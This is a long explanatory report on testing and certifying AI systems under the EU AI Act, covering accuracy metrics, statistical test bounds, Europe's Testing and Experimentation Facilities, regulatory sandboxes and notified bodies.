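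Each of the six dimensions is divided into risk areas. Reliability, for example, includes performance in ordinary conditions, robustness, error interception and uncertainty estimation. In each area, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives, chooses criteria for meeting them, and documents the measures taken in the data, the AI component, its embedding in the wider system, and its operation. The assessor then judges the area as a whole. Finally, the assessor assesses all six dimensions together, because improving one can cause problems in another.

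Autischer and colleagues found a medium need for protection in several dimensions but had time to assess only two of them, reliability and fairness.

Their rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right in 53.88% of validation cases, against 25% for random guessing. Testing also showed that its average confidence was only about 27%, so it gave its chosen answer hardly more weight than each of the other three. The original documentation reported accuracy but had not revealed this low confidence. They then added a third collection of photographs and built a much larger network. The new model was right in 68.19% of test cases, above the minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 78.7%.

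These results are less clear than the pass suggests. The new model's test images came partly from the added collection, so some of the gain in accuracy may be due to the different images. Higher confidence is also not always better. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all test images, the model's confidence now exceeds its accuracy by about ten percentage points. The calibration check in the list by Buscemi and colleagues is meant to catch such a mismatch.

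Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men, and it ranged from about 62% for African-American faces to almost 70% for Caucasian ones. Autischer and colleagues considered these gaps acceptable. Software had estimated race, gender and age from the photographs, so its mistakes affect the group figures. For people over 70, accuracy was only 45.61%. They accepted this because they could not find more training pictures and because older people were not the main audience of the art installation. They add that other uses would require a solution before certification, so the same model could pass for an interactive film but fail for a care home.

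Meeting the catalogue's criteria did not make the system legally compliant. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity, and completing it is not one of the Act's assessment procedures. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. It would first have to make sure the use is legal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

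### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

The 60% minimum in the emotion study is one of several choices that could have been made differently. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four such choices in every evaluation: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. Its main example is an app that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answers "no melanoma" would almost always be right but would never find a case.

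The same thing can happen at the office door. Suppose 2,000 employees and 20 strangers arrive. A broken lock that opens for everyone gives the correct result in 2,000 of 2,020 cases, an accuracy of 99.0%. A working camera that stops all 20 strangers but also rejects 20 employees is also correct in 2,000 cases, so its accuracy is the same.

Other metrics distinguish the broken lock from the camera. Recall is the proportion of strangers that the system stops, which is 0% for the lock and 100% for the camera. Precision is the proportion of rejected people who are strangers, which is 50% for the camera because half of the people it turns away work there. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is 67% for the camera. A provider could truthfully advertise the camera by its 99% accuracy or 100% recall, even though a competitor could truthfully describe it by its 50% precision.

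None of these numbers reflects how much each error matters. A missed melanoma can kill a patient, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination and some anxiety. A developer can give one error more weight than the other, but choosing the weight is an ethical decision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting the metrics separately, since a combined score makes it hard for an outsider to see how the developer weighted them. The Act helps by requiring the technical documentation to justify the choice of metrics and give the accuracy for specific groups of people.

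The choice of test data can hide a fault. A developer may test a system on enough women and enough Black people but too few Black women to notice that it fails on them. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports a fault of this kind in a face search program that British police use. The testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police pictures. When the person was not in the database, the program at one setting returned a wrong match in 3.8% of searches for women, 5.5% for Black people, 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

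These results also depend on the match threshold, where a higher number is stricter:

| Match threshold | Searches that missed a person in the database | Searches that wrongly matched someone not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Imagine an assessor who allows at most 5% missed matches and 1% wrong matches. The program passes at 0.85 and fails at every other threshold in the table. (An office door with 2,000 enrolled faces would produce fewer wrong matches than a database of 180,000, so the figures don't carry over directly.)

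The verdict on fairness also changes. At 0.80, the program wrongly matched Black and Asian people far more often than White people. At 0.90, that difference disappeared because it made no wrong matches, but it missed 13% of the searches for Black people and only 2% of those for Asian people. In a police search, a wrong match can bring an innocent person under suspicion. An assessor who looked only at wrong matches would approve the stricter setting for both police searches and office doors, but this would be a mistake at the door, where a missed match leaves an employee outside.

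The police case also shows how difficult it is to agree on an acceptable remaining risk. The British government's *Summary* (2025) of the test relies on trained operators and investigators to check every possible match by eye. The National Physical Laboratory had expressly left these checks out of its evaluation, so its figures do not show how well they work. The government has also bought a new algorithm and asked for an inspection. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. People wrongly listed as suspects bore the risk of the longer lists that benefited the forces.

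Pass marks can be set in advance. *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure login, does this for components that check a user's identity, such as a phone's fingerprint reader. At the lowest level, a component may accept fewer than 1% of the wrong people and reject fewer than 7% of the right ones, in a test with 25 people. The highest level lowers these limits to 0.01% and 5%, and requires 245 people. Attacks with fakes have separate limits. The vendor chooses the match threshold but has to keep it fixed, and the laboratory measures both error rates at that setting. Otherwise the vendor could show a low rate of wrong acceptances at a strict threshold and a low rate of wrong rejections at a loose one.

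The AI Act's harmonised standards will probably not contain such numbers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy and robustness to describe how providers should select, measure and document metrics, but to let providers set the thresholds. This is understandable because the standard has to cover uses as different as exam marking and border control, but somebody still has to choose a number for each use. The FIDO Alliance's requirements suggest that a standard can set the numbers itself when it covers one narrow kind of product.

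### What 3,000 clean trials can support

Suppose the assessor requires the camera to admit fewer than one stranger in a thousand. The assessor then has to decide how many strangers to test it on.

Call the unknown rate of wrong admissions *p*. The probability that the camera stops one stranger is 1 − *p*, and the probability that it stops *n* strangers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. If *p* is large, such a clean run is unlikely. The assessor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

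(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, it is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a failure. The probability that the camera is good enough also depends on what the assessor knew about it before the test, so the test alone does not show that this probability is 95%.

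The test in the opening example, in which 500 volunteers walk past the camera, half of them not enrolled, now looks rather weak. Even if the camera stops all 250 unenrolled people, the result supports only the claim that it wrongly admits fewer than 1.2% of strangers. With ten strangers a day, a rate just under that limit would still let in an intruder about every eight working days.

A system can fail some trials and still pass, but each failure increases the number of trials needed. After one wrong admission, the bound rises from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so the assessor needs about 4,700 trials to support the same 0.1%. The assessor has to fix the number of trials in advance or use a method designed for continuous checking, because a provider that keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually get a lucky result. Larger tests can allow more failures. In *Integrating Testing and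 Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), software that recognises stop signs can miss up to 148 signs in 100,000 pictures and still meet its target.

The method becomes impractical for very rare failures. Aviation rules allow critical functions such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours, as Levy and Perl note. By the same formula, showing that a system fails at most once in a billion trials would take three billion trials without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes how a mathematical proof can reduce this number. If the proof rules out failures for 99% of the inputs that occur in use, testers only have to sample the remaining 1% and need a hundredth of the trials. But such exact proofs are feasible only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, according to Levy and Perl, and modern face recognition networks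 are far larger.

Levy and Perl favour a statistical tool called RoMA. It makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. The method needs far fewer samples, but it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, at least after a mathematical transformation, which is not always true. In a comparison on small networks where the exact answer was known, its estimates were off by less than 1%. If this means one percentage point, the tool is much too coarse to support a limit of 0.1%. It also measures only the effect of small changes to known inputs, so its estimates don't cover a stranger's face, which differs from an employee's by more than a small change.

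### When the calculation no longer holds

The formula 3/*n* requires independent trials that are representative of real use. Both conditions often fail.

The searches in the police test were not independent. At the strictest threshold, the program made no wrong match in 3,914 searches, which by the formula would support a rate below 0.08%. But the 3,914 photographs showed only 401 people. If one volunteer resembles somebody in the database, most of that volunteer's pictures may produce a wrong match, so ten pictures of one person provide much less information than pictures of ten people. Counting each person once gives a bound of 3/401, or about 0.75%, roughly ten times higher. The correct bound probably lies between the two. At the 0.80 threshold, the National Physical Laboratory reports a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give.

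Representative trials are harder still. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) argues that a valid test needs a precise description of the situations the system will meet, random samples of those situations, and a minimum performance level set in advance. For the camera, the description would have to cover lighting at different hours, weather, hats and glasses, and the ages and skin colours of the people who approach.

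Suppose all 3,000 strangers came by day, but one in ten real approaches happens after dark. The test supports a false acceptance rate below 0.1% by day but provides no evidence about the rate at night. In the worst case, the camera admits every stranger after dark, and the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or slightly over 10%. To support the same 0.1% limit at night, the assessor needs another 3,000 trials in the dark with no stranger admitted.

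If the test covers all conditions but in the wrong proportions, the assessor can correct the result by weighting each class of situation by how often it occurs in use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes. For example, if a camera admits 10 of 500 strangers in the dark and none of 500 by day, the raw failure rate is 1%. If only a tenth of real approaches happen in the dark, the corrected estimate is 0.2%. This requires knowing the real proportions, which change if, for example, the company introduces a night shift.

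Growth in the number of enrolled employees is a less obvious change. If the company enrols 4,000 employees instead of 2,000, a stranger is about twice as likely to resemble somebody on the list, so a rate of 0.1% becomes roughly 0.2% even if the software and lighting stay the same.

The inference no longer holds after a model update, because the 3,000 trials tested the old version. Retraining on more faces usually improves average accuracy, but it can also introduce errors on individual faces that the old version handled correctly. The formula doesn't account for the similarity between the two versions. Unless the assessor can show that the update leaves the face comparison unchanged, the new version starts with no trials, so a provider that retrains every month would need 3,000 new strangers each month.

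An assessor can record the 3,000 approaches once and run the recordings through each new version of the software. This costs much less than repeating the approaches and can reveal faults that an update has introduced. But if the provider sees which recordings cause errors, it can adjust the software until those errors disappear, and the test then no longer shows how the camera performs on people outside the recordings. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* calls reliance on fixed test sets a "popular fallacy". For software that runs on ordinary devices, the FIDO Alliance's safeguard is to give the laboratory sole control of the software during the test and bar the vendor from receiving or keeping the test images.

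## What do Europe's AI testing centres do?

The European Union and some of its member states fund four Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), where companies can try out AI products under realistic conditions before selling them. They fund these facilities because few small companies can afford the tests that a careful assessor would want to see. An entrance camera needs to be tested on thousands of strangers and at a glass door that faces the sun, tumour-finding software on hospital scans, and a weeding robot in a weedy field. A TEF can test a product and advise its maker, but it cannot approve the product, and no company has to use one.

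### Four networks

Each TEF is a network of organisations such as laboratories, universities, hospitals and research farms. agrifoodTEF covers farming and food production, TEF-Health covers medical software and robots, and AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing. CitCom.ai covers AI for cities, with an initial focus on power, mobility and connectivity.

TEF-Health began as a five-year project in January 2023, and the four networks held a joint launch in Copenhagen on 27 June that year. *Europe launches massive AI test facilities*, a press release from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, the research institute in Trento that leads agrifoodTEF, puts the total investment at €220 million and the number of partners at 128. Each TEF has a budget of €40 million to €60 million. According to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network, a group of EU-funded advice centres for companies, half of this comes from Digital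 Europe, the EU's funding programme for bringing digital technology into use. The rest comes from other EU funds, national and regional governments, or the partners' own resources.

The four TEFs have sites in 16 member states. TEF-Health alone, which the Charité hospital in Berlin coordinates, has 52 partners in nine countries. The larger sites are called nodes and the smaller ones satellites. Companies are supposed to reach all of them through a single online entry point, according to Technopolis Group's *Interim Evaluation of Digital Europe Programme* (2026), which the European Commission used for its own evaluation.

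The TEFs do not cover every sector. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, coordinates the French partners in three of the TEFs and subsidises only products related to a TEF's theme. The provider of the entrance camera would have to persuade CitCom.ai that a camera at an office door is a smart-city product. No TEF is dedicated to hiring tools, credit scoring or exam marking. An outside test would be especially useful for these, because the AI Act lets their providers assess themselves.

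### How finished a product has to be

Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8. The scale, which NASA devised for space technology, runs from level 1, where researchers have observed a basic principle, to level 9, where the finished product has worked in ordinary use. A weeding robot reaches level 6 when a prototype works in a setting that resembles a farm, such as a test field. At level 7 the prototype works on a real farm. At level 8 the robot is complete and has passed its tests in the form the company intends to sell.

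At these levels, a realistic test is possible and the company can still correct faults before customers encounter them. But a TEF may test a prototype that differs from the product the company eventually sells. The results may then not apply to that product, just as a test of the entrance camera may not apply after a software update.

### From application to report

Suppose a company with thirty employees has written software that marks possible tumours on lung scans and wants to test it through TEF-Health. Under TEF-Health's call for applications, the company registers online and declares that it is a small or medium-sized firm based in the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no shareholders from outside this area. It also declares that it has received no more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three financial years, and that its software has reached readiness level 6, a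 claim TEF-Health accepts without checking.

Experts then score the application from 1 to 7 on six criteria. They cannot give a 4, so they have to come down on one side of the middle. Novelty and a feasible timeline count for 15% of the total, unmet medical need for 10%, technical soundness for 15%, the fit with TEF-Health's services for 25%, the expected gain in readiness for 20%, and the budget and finances for 15%. If the lung software scores 6, 5, 6, 7, 5 and 6, its total is

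0.15 × 6 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.95

TEF-Health sets no pass mark. It sends every eligible application, with its score, to selected partners, who decide which companies to work with. None of the criteria concerns the harm the software could do if it failed, so the scheme favours promising products over risky ones. That makes sense for a programme meant to bring products to market, but it would be a strange way to choose products for a safety inspection.

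The evaluation should take 45 working days. A partner with free capacity then sends a quotation, and the two sides sign a service agreement. In TEF-Health's catalogue, LNE charges €3,000 to €6,000 each for developing an evaluation method, assessing the quality of a dataset and testing robustness. Measuring the software's performance on a set of test data costs €6,000 to €12,000. All four services together would cost €15,000 to €30,000. The catalogue doesn't list the size of the discount on each service.

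The discount counts as state aid under EU law. The de minimis rule exempts up to €300,000 of aid per company over three years from the usual approval procedure. A company that has already received €290,000 under this rule could take only another €10,000 in discounts.

LNE also offers help with planning the evaluation. For the lung software, the plan would have to specify which scans to use, what counts as a missed tumour and how many misses are acceptable. Hospitals in the network can supply annotated patient data, which a firm of thirty people would struggle to get on its own. LNE would then run the software on the scans and report the results. If the software missed no tumours in 300 scans that contained them, the calculation used for the entrance camera would support a miss rate below 1%, provided the scans are independent and resemble those the software will process in hospitals.

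The contract comes under private law and the parties settle its terms themselves, so a company could probably keep an unflattering report private.

The catalogue also includes services for developing and improving algorithms, and some partners, such as the Swedish research institute RISE, offer both development and testing. This is convenient for companies, because the people who find a fault can help fix it. But a good test result is weaker evidence for outsiders if the institute that ran the test also helped build the software.

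### What the published tests measured

Most published accounts of TEF tests are success stories, and they contain few measurements.

The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025) gives the example of Median Technologies, a French company with around 250 employees that uses AI to analyse medical images of cancer patients. The company wanted to check the quality of its products and prepare for the AI Act. LNE examined the documentation on how the company develops and evaluates its systems, including design documents, the risk analysis and the evaluation plan. It identified missing information, which gave the company a list of gaps to fill before certification.

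LNE's review of Median's software is useful, but it was a review of paperwork. The account mentions no test of the software on any scan, so it doesn't show how many tumours the software finds. In the terms of the checklist by Buscemi and colleagues, LNE applied controls but no tests.

agrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries* describes how ILVO, a Flemish agricultural research institute, ran physical tests on a spraying robot made by the Belgian company Exobotic Technologies. Plant nurseries have to keep the borders of their beds free of weeds, but irrigation lines prevent mowing, so workers spray the borders by hand. The robot drives along them by satellite navigation and does the spraying itself. ILVO tested its battery, drive system, navigation and spraying. The spraying tests took place in an accredited laboratory.

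The account includes no measurements from these tests. It gives "centimetre-level accuracy" as the aim of the navigation test, but doesn't include how far the robot strayed from its route, how long the battery lasted or how much herbicide landed on the plants. A buyer would want these numbers, and ILVO presumably has them.

The stated benefit is an expected saving of up to eight weeks of full-time work per season. In a nursery with 13 kilometres of borders, one treatment by hand takes two people a week, and there are three or four treatments a season, so manual spraying takes six to eight weeks of work in total. Eight weeks is therefore all the manual work in a season with four treatments, which leaves no time for staff to plan the route, fill the tank or fetch the robot when it gets stuck. Exobotic delivered the first machine to a customer in Sweden at the end of 2025, for use from March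 to October 2026. A record of the hours that the customer's staff spent on the robot would be better evidence.

agrifoodTEF's *Testing of weeding performance* describes its test procedure for weeding robots. Testers first record the soil conditions and weather on a field in Austria or at the customer's site. They measure the number and coverage of crops and weeds before and after the robot works, and give the customer a report with both sets of figures. The testers and the customer agree on the crop, the number of repetitions and the locations. The test is normally possible only between April and June.

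When testing a weeding robot, measuring the crops matters as much as measuring the weeds, because a machine that ploughed up the whole plot would also remove 100% of the weeds. Suppose a plot has 400 weeds and 200 sugar beets before the test, and 40 weeds and 190 beets afterwards. The robot has removed 90% of the weeds but also destroyed 5% of the crop. The procedure is simple and sound, but a result from one dry week in May on Austrian soil may not hold on wet clay in Ireland, so the number of repetitions and locations matters a lot. The customer helps decide both and pays for them.

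agrifoodTEF's *FarmingGT* links this service to a weeding robot that uses cameras to tell crops from weeds. The page calls the robot a "game-changer", and claims that it covers up to ten hectares a day and removes weeds with millimetre precision. It includes no weed or crop counts. Interreg Central Europe's *Successful tests for an AI-driven robot for organic agriculture*, from an EU programme for regional cooperation, adds a real finding, which is that soil surveys on the trial sites showed no significant increase in compaction. That matters to farmers, but it concerns the weight and wheels of the robot more than its AI.

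AgroWizard measures nursery trees by camera. It processed up to 10,000 trees an hour under real farming conditions, compared with a few hundred by hand, according to Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future*, an article on a European Commission website. The article also credits the system with fewer human errors, but gives no error rate for either method. Growers use the measurements to grade and price their trees, so frequent errors could cost them money. One way to test accuracy would be to have the system and a careful worker measure the same few hundred trees and compare the results.

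agrifoodTEF also ran a structured discussion of AgroWizard's ethical, legal and social aspects with 25 people from industry, research and policy. They helped to clarify questions such as who controls the growers' data, which a test in a nursery cannot answer.

### A crash test or a test track?

In its press release for the launch, Fondazione Bruno Kessler compared the TEFs with Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and rates them with up to five stars. It also described the TEFs as filters between technology companies and society.

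A TEF is like Euro NCAP in one respect, since neither has the power to approve or ban the products it tests. Carmakers need separate legal approval, and they can sell a car that gets no stars from Euro NCAP.

Euro NCAP's influence comes from three things that the TEFs lack. It puts all cars of the same generation through the same published tests, so buyers can compare them. It can test a car whether or not the manufacturer agrees. It also publishes bad results, such as the Fiat Punto's zero stars in 2017, where buyers can easily find them. A TEF works for companies that apply, tailors the test to the customer, and delivers the report to the customer under a private contract. The public therefore sees only successes, if anything. A company with a weak product can also avoid the TEFs, because the law doesn't require anyone to use them.

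TEFs are more like test tracks that carmakers can rent. Good test tracks make cars safer, but they aren't expected to publish rankings. A buyer who sees "tested at a TEF" learns only where the product was tested, and would need to ask for the report to find out how it performed.

The TEFs could work more like Euro NCAP without new laws. agrifoodTEF already has a procedure for testing weeding robots that would work for any make. If it used the same crop, number of plots and density of weeds in every test, and published the figures for every robot tested, farmers could compare the robots. Companies with mediocre robots would probably not submit them, so agrifoodTEF would have to buy or borrow some robots itself, as a consumer magazine does.

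### What a TEF report is worth in law

A TEF report has no legal force of its own. It gives no presumption of conformity, and it replaces neither the provider's internal control nor a notified body's certificate. TEF services help a company prepare for CE marking, and LNE's statement that they can lead to it is true only in that sense. LNE's subsidised services include voluntary certification of AI processes, AI functions and management systems, but a company that holds one of these certificates still has to go through the Act's own procedure.

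The report can still serve as evidence. Annex IV of the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", and a TEF report can be one of them. The company behind the lung software could use LNE's figures to support the accuracy it states in its instructions for use. If a market surveillance authority later asks for the documentation, an outside laboratory's measurements will be more convincing than the company's own.

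A notified body can also take the report into account, and a thorough report could mean it has to run fewer tests itself. But it can also disregard the report, and would have good reason to if the report covered an older version of the software or a different group of patients. According to the Act's recitals, TEFs can also give notified bodies technical and scientific support directly, which may help those that know medical devices well but have little experience with machine learning.

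TEF-Health's partners included notified bodies, according to its launch announcement, so the same organisation could be in a position to both advise a company and assess its product. Article 31 of the AI Act bars notified bodies from activities that conflict with their independence, particularly consultancy. A notified body that advised the lung software company through TEF-Health would therefore have to leave the assessment to another body.

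### Regulatory sandboxes

A company may also be unsure what the law requires of its product, and testing will not resolve that. To help with this, the AI Act provides regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time with an authority's supervision and advice. A sandbox is mainly an arrangement with the authority and can consist largely of meetings and documents, whereas a TEF offers laboratories and test fields.

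The makers of the lung software might ask whether retraining on a new hospital's scans would be a substantial modification. They could agree on a plan with the authority, test the retraining under supervision and get an answer before they sell anything. The European Commission expects TEFs to support sandboxes with supervised testing, so LNE could run the tests while the authority dealt with the legal question.

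Unlike a TEF report, the documents from a sandbox have a legal effect. Under Article 57, the authority gives the company an exit report and, on request, written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take these documents "positively into account" to speed up the conformity assessment, which the company still needs, but they don't have to accept the conclusions. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage its tests cause.

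Every member state must have at least one national sandbox, its own or shared with other states, in operation by 2 August 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this deadline by a year. The Commission's AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

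A German pilot project simulated the sandbox procedure with two cases from medical AI and published its final report in March 2026, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* page. The project also produced a document setting out the high-risk requirements for AI-based medical devices. ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre for responsible digitalisation, adds that the project found out what companies expect from a sandbox and narrowed down the services that one should offer. Two cases are few, but it is sensible to settle such questions before companies apply.

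EUSAiR, an EU project, helped other countries by developing guides and templates for setting up and running sandboxes, which it tried out in pilots with companies. The project ran from 1 December 2024 to 1 December 2026, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *EUSAiR* page. Taking part was free. According to an announcement on Futurium, each company sent in a short proposal describing its system and its regulatory questions, then discussed them in a one-hour meeting. The second group of pilots lasted from January to March 2026.

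*The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) describes software that builds on EUSAiR's plans and is meant to make the technical side of sandboxes more uniform. Users assemble tests for a particular AI system and follow the results on dashboards, and outside developers can add their own tests. If many authorities used such a tool, results from the Portuguese and Finnish sandboxes, for example, would be roughly comparable. Someone would still have to check that the added tests measure what their developers claim.

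EUSAiR ended eight months before the new deadline, so national authorities will have to apply its templates largely on their own. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank report on fintech sandboxes, which found that they can help new companies talk to regulators, but that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. Small member states face this risk because their few officials who understand machine learning will also be needed for market surveillance.

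### Testing for the authorities

Much like the camera's provider, a market surveillance authority that suspects a fault in the entrance camera needs hundreds of volunteers, a laboratory and people who know how to test face recognition. Article 84 of the AI Act is meant to meet this need. According to the European Commission's *Article 84* page, the Commission must designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These will test AI systems, mostly products already on sale, at the request of authorities. They will also develop new test methods and give independent technical advice to the authorities, the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented.

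A TEF tests products for companies that want to sell them, while an Article 84 structure would test for an authority that may want to take a product off the market. The same laboratory could have the skills for both, but if it did both, it would sometimes have to test a product it had earlier helped to improve.

| | Who asks for the work | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEF | A company | Before sale | A test report or advice, with no legal force |
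| Regulatory sandbox | A company, under an authority's supervision | Before sale | An exit report that assessors must take into account |
| Notified body | A provider | Before sale, with later audits | A certificate or a refusal |
| Article 84 structure | An authority, the AI Board or the Commission | Mostly after sale | Test results and advice for the authority |

In February 2024 the Commission invited bids for a pilot project to prepare these structures, which it called Union Testing Facilities. The EU would cover the full budget of €1.5 million, according to EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, an entry in a database of EU grants. The winner was to develop methods for testing AI systems against the Act's requirements, try them on real systems, advise and train market surveillance authorities, and contribute to the European standards.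 At the end it was to deliver validated test procedures and tools, training material, and recommendations for permanent facilities.

The call for the pilot closed on 29 May 2024. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* page gives a signing date of around January 2025 for the grant agreement, but this is an estimate based on the usual deadlines. The page does not name an operator. As of December 2026, there seems to be no readily available public record of the pilot's test procedures or of any structure that the Commission has designated under Article 84.

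The budgets are far apart. The €220 million for the TEFs is almost 150 times as much as the €1.5 million for the pilot. The comparison is a little unfair, because the TEFs run for five years and need things like operating theatres and tractors, while the pilot only had to prepare for something larger. Still, the EU has so far spent much more on helping companies bring AI to market than on helping authorities test what is there. For most high-risk uses the Act relies on providers to assess themselves and on authorities to catch the mistakes, so this is the wrong place to be late. (How much of a system the authorities may look at once they do test it is a separate question.)

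### Results so far, and what happens after 2027

By the end of 2024, the four TEFs had supported 311 users, 53 of them small or medium-sized companies, according to the European Commission's evaluation. This was roughly their first year, since they were due to open fully in January 2024. But only about one in six users was a smaller company, which is surprising because the programme's discounts are meant for such companies.

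agrifoodTEF had served 175 different clients by November 2025, according to Interreg Central Europe's *Agrifood TEF* (2025). The article describes them as European start-ups. It isn't clear whether the Commission's "users" and these "clients" were counted in the same way, so the two figures don't show how fast the TEFs have grown.

Both figures measure activity, and a company that received an hour of advice may count as much as one that tested a robot in a field for a month. The Commission acknowledges that it has no systematic data on how users benefited. Its official target is for organisations to decide to integrate AI into their products, processes or services in 100 cases by 2030. The evaluation has no data on this yet but marks the indicator as on track. The only TEF target it marks as fully achieved is for investment, which reached €189.7 million against a goal of €180 million.

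The data are missing because organisations that receive Digital Europe money have no formal duty to track what happens to the people and companies they serve, and data protection rules limit what they can pass on. The outside study by Technopolis Group doesn't fill the gap, because its chapter on testing facilities and similar infrastructure relies on documents, use cases from the facilities' own websites and interviews with the organisations that run them. Technopolis concludes that such facilities add value for Europe, but that investment alone will not be enough to realise their potential.

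In May 2024, before the TEFs had finished their first full year, the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, criticised the Commission's monitoring of AI projects in general. It complained of missing performance indicators, too few checks on projects after they end, and the lack of an accurate overview of what the EU has funded, as the news outlet Science|Business reported in *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). Although the auditors were not assessing the TEFs specifically, their criticisms describe the TEFs' situation quite well.

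The evidence that TEFs make AI products better consists mainly of success stories chosen by the TEFs and their funders. TEFs may still improve products. LNE found gaps in Median's documents, and a robot tested in ILVO's laboratory is probably better for it. It would help to know how many faults TEF tests found and companies then corrected, which the partners could count without naming any customer.

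CoordinaTEF, a project that coordinates the four networks, may provide better data. According to Trust-IT, one of its partners, the planned results include a collection of performance indicators, a catalogue of shared services, and an analysis of the TEFs' business models to show what the TEFs need to survive in the long term.

The launch announcement called the TEFs "permanent", but TEF-Health's funding ends on 31 December 2027, and its call for applications will close by then. The programme is still growing, and the European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025) reports that money from the 2025–2027 work programme will add generative AI to the TEFs. For the EU's next long-term budget, the Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund with a section for digital investment, but this does not yet commit the EU to keeping the TEFs.

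The hospitals, institutes and laboratories will mostly still be there in 2028, since many of them are much older than the TEFs, but the discounts, the common entry point and the coordination between countries could disappear. The timing would be bad for companies like the maker of the lung software, because the AI Act's rules for medical devices start to apply on 2 August 2028, seven months after TEF-Health's funding runs out.

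## How can public bodies and companies share the work of certification?

Public bodies and companies share the work of certifying AI in at least five ways. A state can designate private assessors, co-own a testing company with private partners, pay a research consortium to write criteria, issue certificates through a public laboratory, or publish free test software with help from industry. Only a designated assessor can issue the certificate that the AI Act requires for some high-risk systems. The other arrangements are voluntary, and so far they have produced more criteria, tools and advice than certificates.

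To compare ways of sharing certification work, it helps to ask who writes the criteria, who tests, who pays, who is liable if a certificate is wrong, and who sees the results.

### Private assessors designated by the state

When a member state designates a notified body, it is usually giving a public task to a private company. Legislators and standards committees write the criteria, the notified body examines the system, and the provider pays.

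Two large certification companies have prepared to do this for biometric systems such as the entrance camera. DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and said it was the first. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council.

Accreditation alone doesn't make a company a notified body. DEKRA's announcement describes the company as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" but doesn't mention designation. TÜV SÜD, a German competitor, is more cautious and says in an undated notice that the procedures for designating notified bodies are still under way. A provider should therefore look for the assessor in the Commission's NANDO database before signing a contract, and check the dates in the sales material. DEKRA's *EU AI Act*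 page gives providers of biometric systems a compliance deadline of 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment moved it to December 2027.

A provider remains liable for its AI system even after an assessor certifies it. Suppose the entrance camera keeps a door locked during a fire and an employee is hurt. The employee would normally claim from the provider, because new EU product liability rules treat software as a product. These rules cover products sold after 9 December 2026. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the member state takes on the liability itself. But whether an injured person can claim from a notified body depends on national law, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 in a case about faulty breast implants.

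The provider must upload a copy of the certificate to the EU database, most of which is public, but the assessment report is not published. A notified body must also report refusals to its national authority and to the other notified bodies, so a provider cannot hide a camera's rejection from the next assessor.

### Companies with a public shareholder

Some German states have become part-owners of AI testing companies. In May 2021, the state of Hesse and VDE announced plans for a joint AI Quality & Testing Hub (VDE, 2021). VDE is an electrical engineering association that also writes standards and certifies products. The two founded the company, AIQ for short, in December 2022 and opened it in Frankfurt in February 2023.

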